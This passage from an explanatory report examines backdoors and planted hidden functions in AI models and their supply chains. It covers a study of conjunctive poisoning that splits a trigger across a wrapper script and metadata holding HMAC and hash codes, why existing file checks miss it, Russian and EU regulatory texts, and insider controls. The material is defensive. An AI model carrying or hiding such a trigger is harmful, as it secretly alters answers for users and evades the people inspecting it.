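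A more thorough option is to have people read every template. This looks practical because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A small team could read each template once and then review only new ones. The 1999 document had laboratories do roughly the same with branches in source code.

A later experiment spread the condition over two files. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, used a wrapper, which is a script that prepares the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file that holds its settings. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The metadata holds two codes, and the wrapper changes the answer only if it can recompute both:

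HMAC_k(marker) = a and SHA256(N(W)) = h.

The first code, a, is a hash that depends on a secret key k. The second, h, is an ordinary hash of the wrapper's text W, computed after a step N that ignores spacing and comments. Someone who reads the metadata sees only two strings that look meaningless. In the experiments, the payload was a harmless banner added to the answer.

Arif and colleagues tested 15 models, five of them in their main comparison. The added text appeared in 91% to 100% of those five models' answers at first, and in 68% to 82% after the researchers applied any one of four existing checks. This drop is weak evidence that the checks work, since the researchers attribute it partly to how the answers were displayed and processed. For one model, the rate fell from 98% to 75% after the researchers signed the model but not the wrapper, even though signing only the model cannot affect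 the wrapper's output.

It is more useful to ask which checks could have stopped the wrapper from running its hidden branch:

- Inspecting the metadata could not, because the codes reveal nothing.
- Scanning the wrapper's text could do so only in part.
- A filter on prompts and answers could hide the result, but the branch would still run.
- Signing every file, including the wrapper and metadata, would stop anyone who altered them after the signing.

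The researchers say publishers on open model sites rarely sign the whole package, though they give no figures. They also propose comparing the wrapper with a trusted copy before each answer, which added less than 0.5% to response time. Neither method helps if the wrapper was already malicious when somebody signed it or chose it as the trusted copy.

The wrapper needs the key k to recompute the first code, but the attacker keeps k out of the published files and supplies it separately when the program runs. The function would therefore stay dormant on a stranger's computer unless the attacker could also change the settings there. So the attack suits someone who installs or operates the system, such as a contractor, better than someone who posts files and waits for downloads. A programmer who read the wrapper would see a branch that alters answers, even if they couldn't tell when it runs.

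The next table compares a trigger that the original publisher trained in with one that a repackager added later.

| Control | What a pass proves | Publisher's trigger in the weights | Repackager's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | No known malware or dangerous loading code | Passes | Passes |
| Signature | The signer released exactly this file | Passes | Caught if the customer insists on the original publisher's signature on every file |
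| Rebuild | The file is an honest conversion of the source weights | Passes | Caught in the weights, but not in the template |
| Bill of materials | What somebody declared | Passes | Passes |
| Signed training record | Which data produced the weights | Visible to an inspector who can read the data and recognizes the examples | Caught in the weights, because they no longer match the record |
| Template comparison | The template is the official one | Passes | Caught in the template |

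### The Bank of Russia's recommendations

File controls work best against people who tamper with somebody else's model. When the vendor's own staff plant a hidden function, customers depend more on what the vendor must tell them. The Bank of Russia's June 2026 recommendations to financial firms cover both cases.

The bank's document lists the "backdoor (zakladka)" under two threats: poisoned training data and unauthorized modification of the model. To counter poisoning, the bank recommends that firms check where data came from, verify its integrity, document every change and test the model for poisoning right after training. To counter unauthorized modification, it recommends that they check components for vulnerabilities, use cryptography to verify the model and its code, and record changes to the code and documentation.

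The bank says that firms should use test data that differs from the training data and store the two separately, but a test set without the trigger phrase won't set off the hidden function. If a firm detects poisoned data and can't clean it, the bank recommends mixing in verified data and repeating the test until it finds no more poisoning. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data, so adding verified data might leave the function in place and make the poisoned examples harder to notice.

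For purchased models, the Bank of Russia recommends that each firm develop its own method for deciding how far to trust a vendor, and it suggests 14 factors to consider. They include regular audit reports, penetration test results, a software specification, evidence of where the data came from, and a threat model that includes insiders. Another factor, which the bank singled out in its announcement, is whether the vendor has opened the model to a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Such a program might well find a trigger made of ordinary words, but it is very unlikely to find a long random one.

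The bank also recommends contract terms that make the vendor liable for security breaches in its service and require it to report vulnerabilities and incidents promptly. These terms would not clearly cover a leftover test function, because a vendor may not regard its own tool as a vulnerability. A firm that wants to know about such functions would have to add a clause asking the vendor to declare every input or condition under which the model or the software around it is designed to behave differently. The vendor could answer without giving away secrets, for example by disclosing that the model contains a fingerprint and what the fingerprint does, but not the query.

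Perhaps the bank's most useful recommendation is that a person confirm the AI's result and be able to change it. This applies where AI automatically carries out critical operations, such as payments, and the firm rates the risk as high. The recommendation doesn't mention hidden functions, but at the insurer, this person might stop a fraudulent payment without knowing why the model had approved it. All of these measures are recommendations, so firms can choose which to adopt.

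### FSTEC, the EU and binding duties

Order no. 117 of the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which is binding on Russian state bodies and covers state information systems, took effect on March 1, 2026. Anton Basharin, a managing director at Swordfish Security, summarizes its points on AI in the slides *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ*. Point 60 covers the protection of data, models, parameters and processes, and point 61 covers statistical criteria for unreliable answers and how to respond to them. Such criteria can reveal a model that often goes wrong, but a trigger that affects one answer in a million would hardly change the statistics.

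Basharin also presents a testing method with 117 requirements (the order has the same number, which seems to be a coincidence). The method appears to come from a consortium of AI security researchers in which he leads a working group, and it draws on the order and on a document that FSTEC approved on April 12, 2026. Its main requirements include approved data sources, a bill of materials, signed versions, checks on pretrained models and a signature check when a firm deploys the model. Basharin estimates that software can do 70% to 80% of the work and leaves the rest, such as approving data sources, to experts. The slides list data poisoning among the threats but do not name planted functions.

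Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that decide on credit or jobs, to protect them against outsiders who try to alter their behavior. Where appropriate, this includes measures against attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on pretrained components ("model poisoning"). Because the requirement applies to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", it fits a poisoned download much better than a function that the provider built in. Another article, on instructions for users, comes closer to a duty of disclosure. It requires providers to describe known circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, which would seem to include a trigger that the provider knows about.

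These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. International standards, including ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The American procurement laws in the Anthropic case mention an "unwanted function", but they let the government exclude a supplier rather than requiring suppliers to declare anything.

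| Text | Binding? | Names planted functions? | Must the vendor declare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Гостехкомиссия's 1999 document | For software that protects state secrets | Yes | In effect, since inspectors compare the code with the documentation |
| Bank of Russia's recommendations | No | Yes | No, but contracts should require notice of vulnerabilities |
| FSTEC's order no. 117 | For state information systems | Not in Basharin's summary | Not in Basharin's summary |
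| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Only poisoning by outsiders | Indirectly, as a known circumstance that affects the system |

Only the oldest text in the table makes documentation the test of whether a function is allowed, and it was written for programs that an inspector could read.

### Controls inside the developer

The developers who create a test function are best placed to keep it from being forgotten. They can start with an inventory that records each function's trigger, effect, location, owner and removal deadline. The vendor could also consult this inventory when a customer asks for a declaration.

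People can know about a function and still leave it in, as Berkeley did with sendmail's debugging option. A release procedure therefore needs someone with the authority to hold back a version until the inventory is clear.

Developers can remove a hidden function much more easily if it was never in the model's weights, like ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer". A trigger in the weights can survive further training, as the "Sleeper Agents" experiments showed, and developers cannot remove it by deleting a line of code. They can avoid this problem by keeping test functions in the surrounding software, where a setting turns them off for customers. If a test requires special weights, they can train a separate copy for it and never build the released model from that copy. Checksums can then confirm that customers received the right file.

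A second person's approval for changes to the training data protects against a dishonest engineer as well as a careless one. How well it works depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose that the engineer at the insurance company planted k = 20 examples, which was enough for some of the models that Li and colleagues tested. If the reviewer reads r examples at random from a set of N, the chance of missing all the planted ones is roughly

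(1 − r/N)^k.

A reviewer who reads 100 of the 10,000 examples has only an 18% chance of seeing a planted one. If the company logs each addition separately and the engineer's batch contained 500 examples, reading 100 of those raises the chance to about 99% for the same amount of work. The reviewer still has to recognize the example as suspicious, and the method fails if the reviewer and the engineer are working together.

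Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list separation of duties, approval procedures, access control and audit logs as similar defenses against insiders. They give no figures on how much these help. The evidence comes mainly from failures, such as the sendmail option and the Interbase password, which show what can happen without these controls. Successes are much harder to count because a developer whose review caught a planted function would have little reason to report it publicly.
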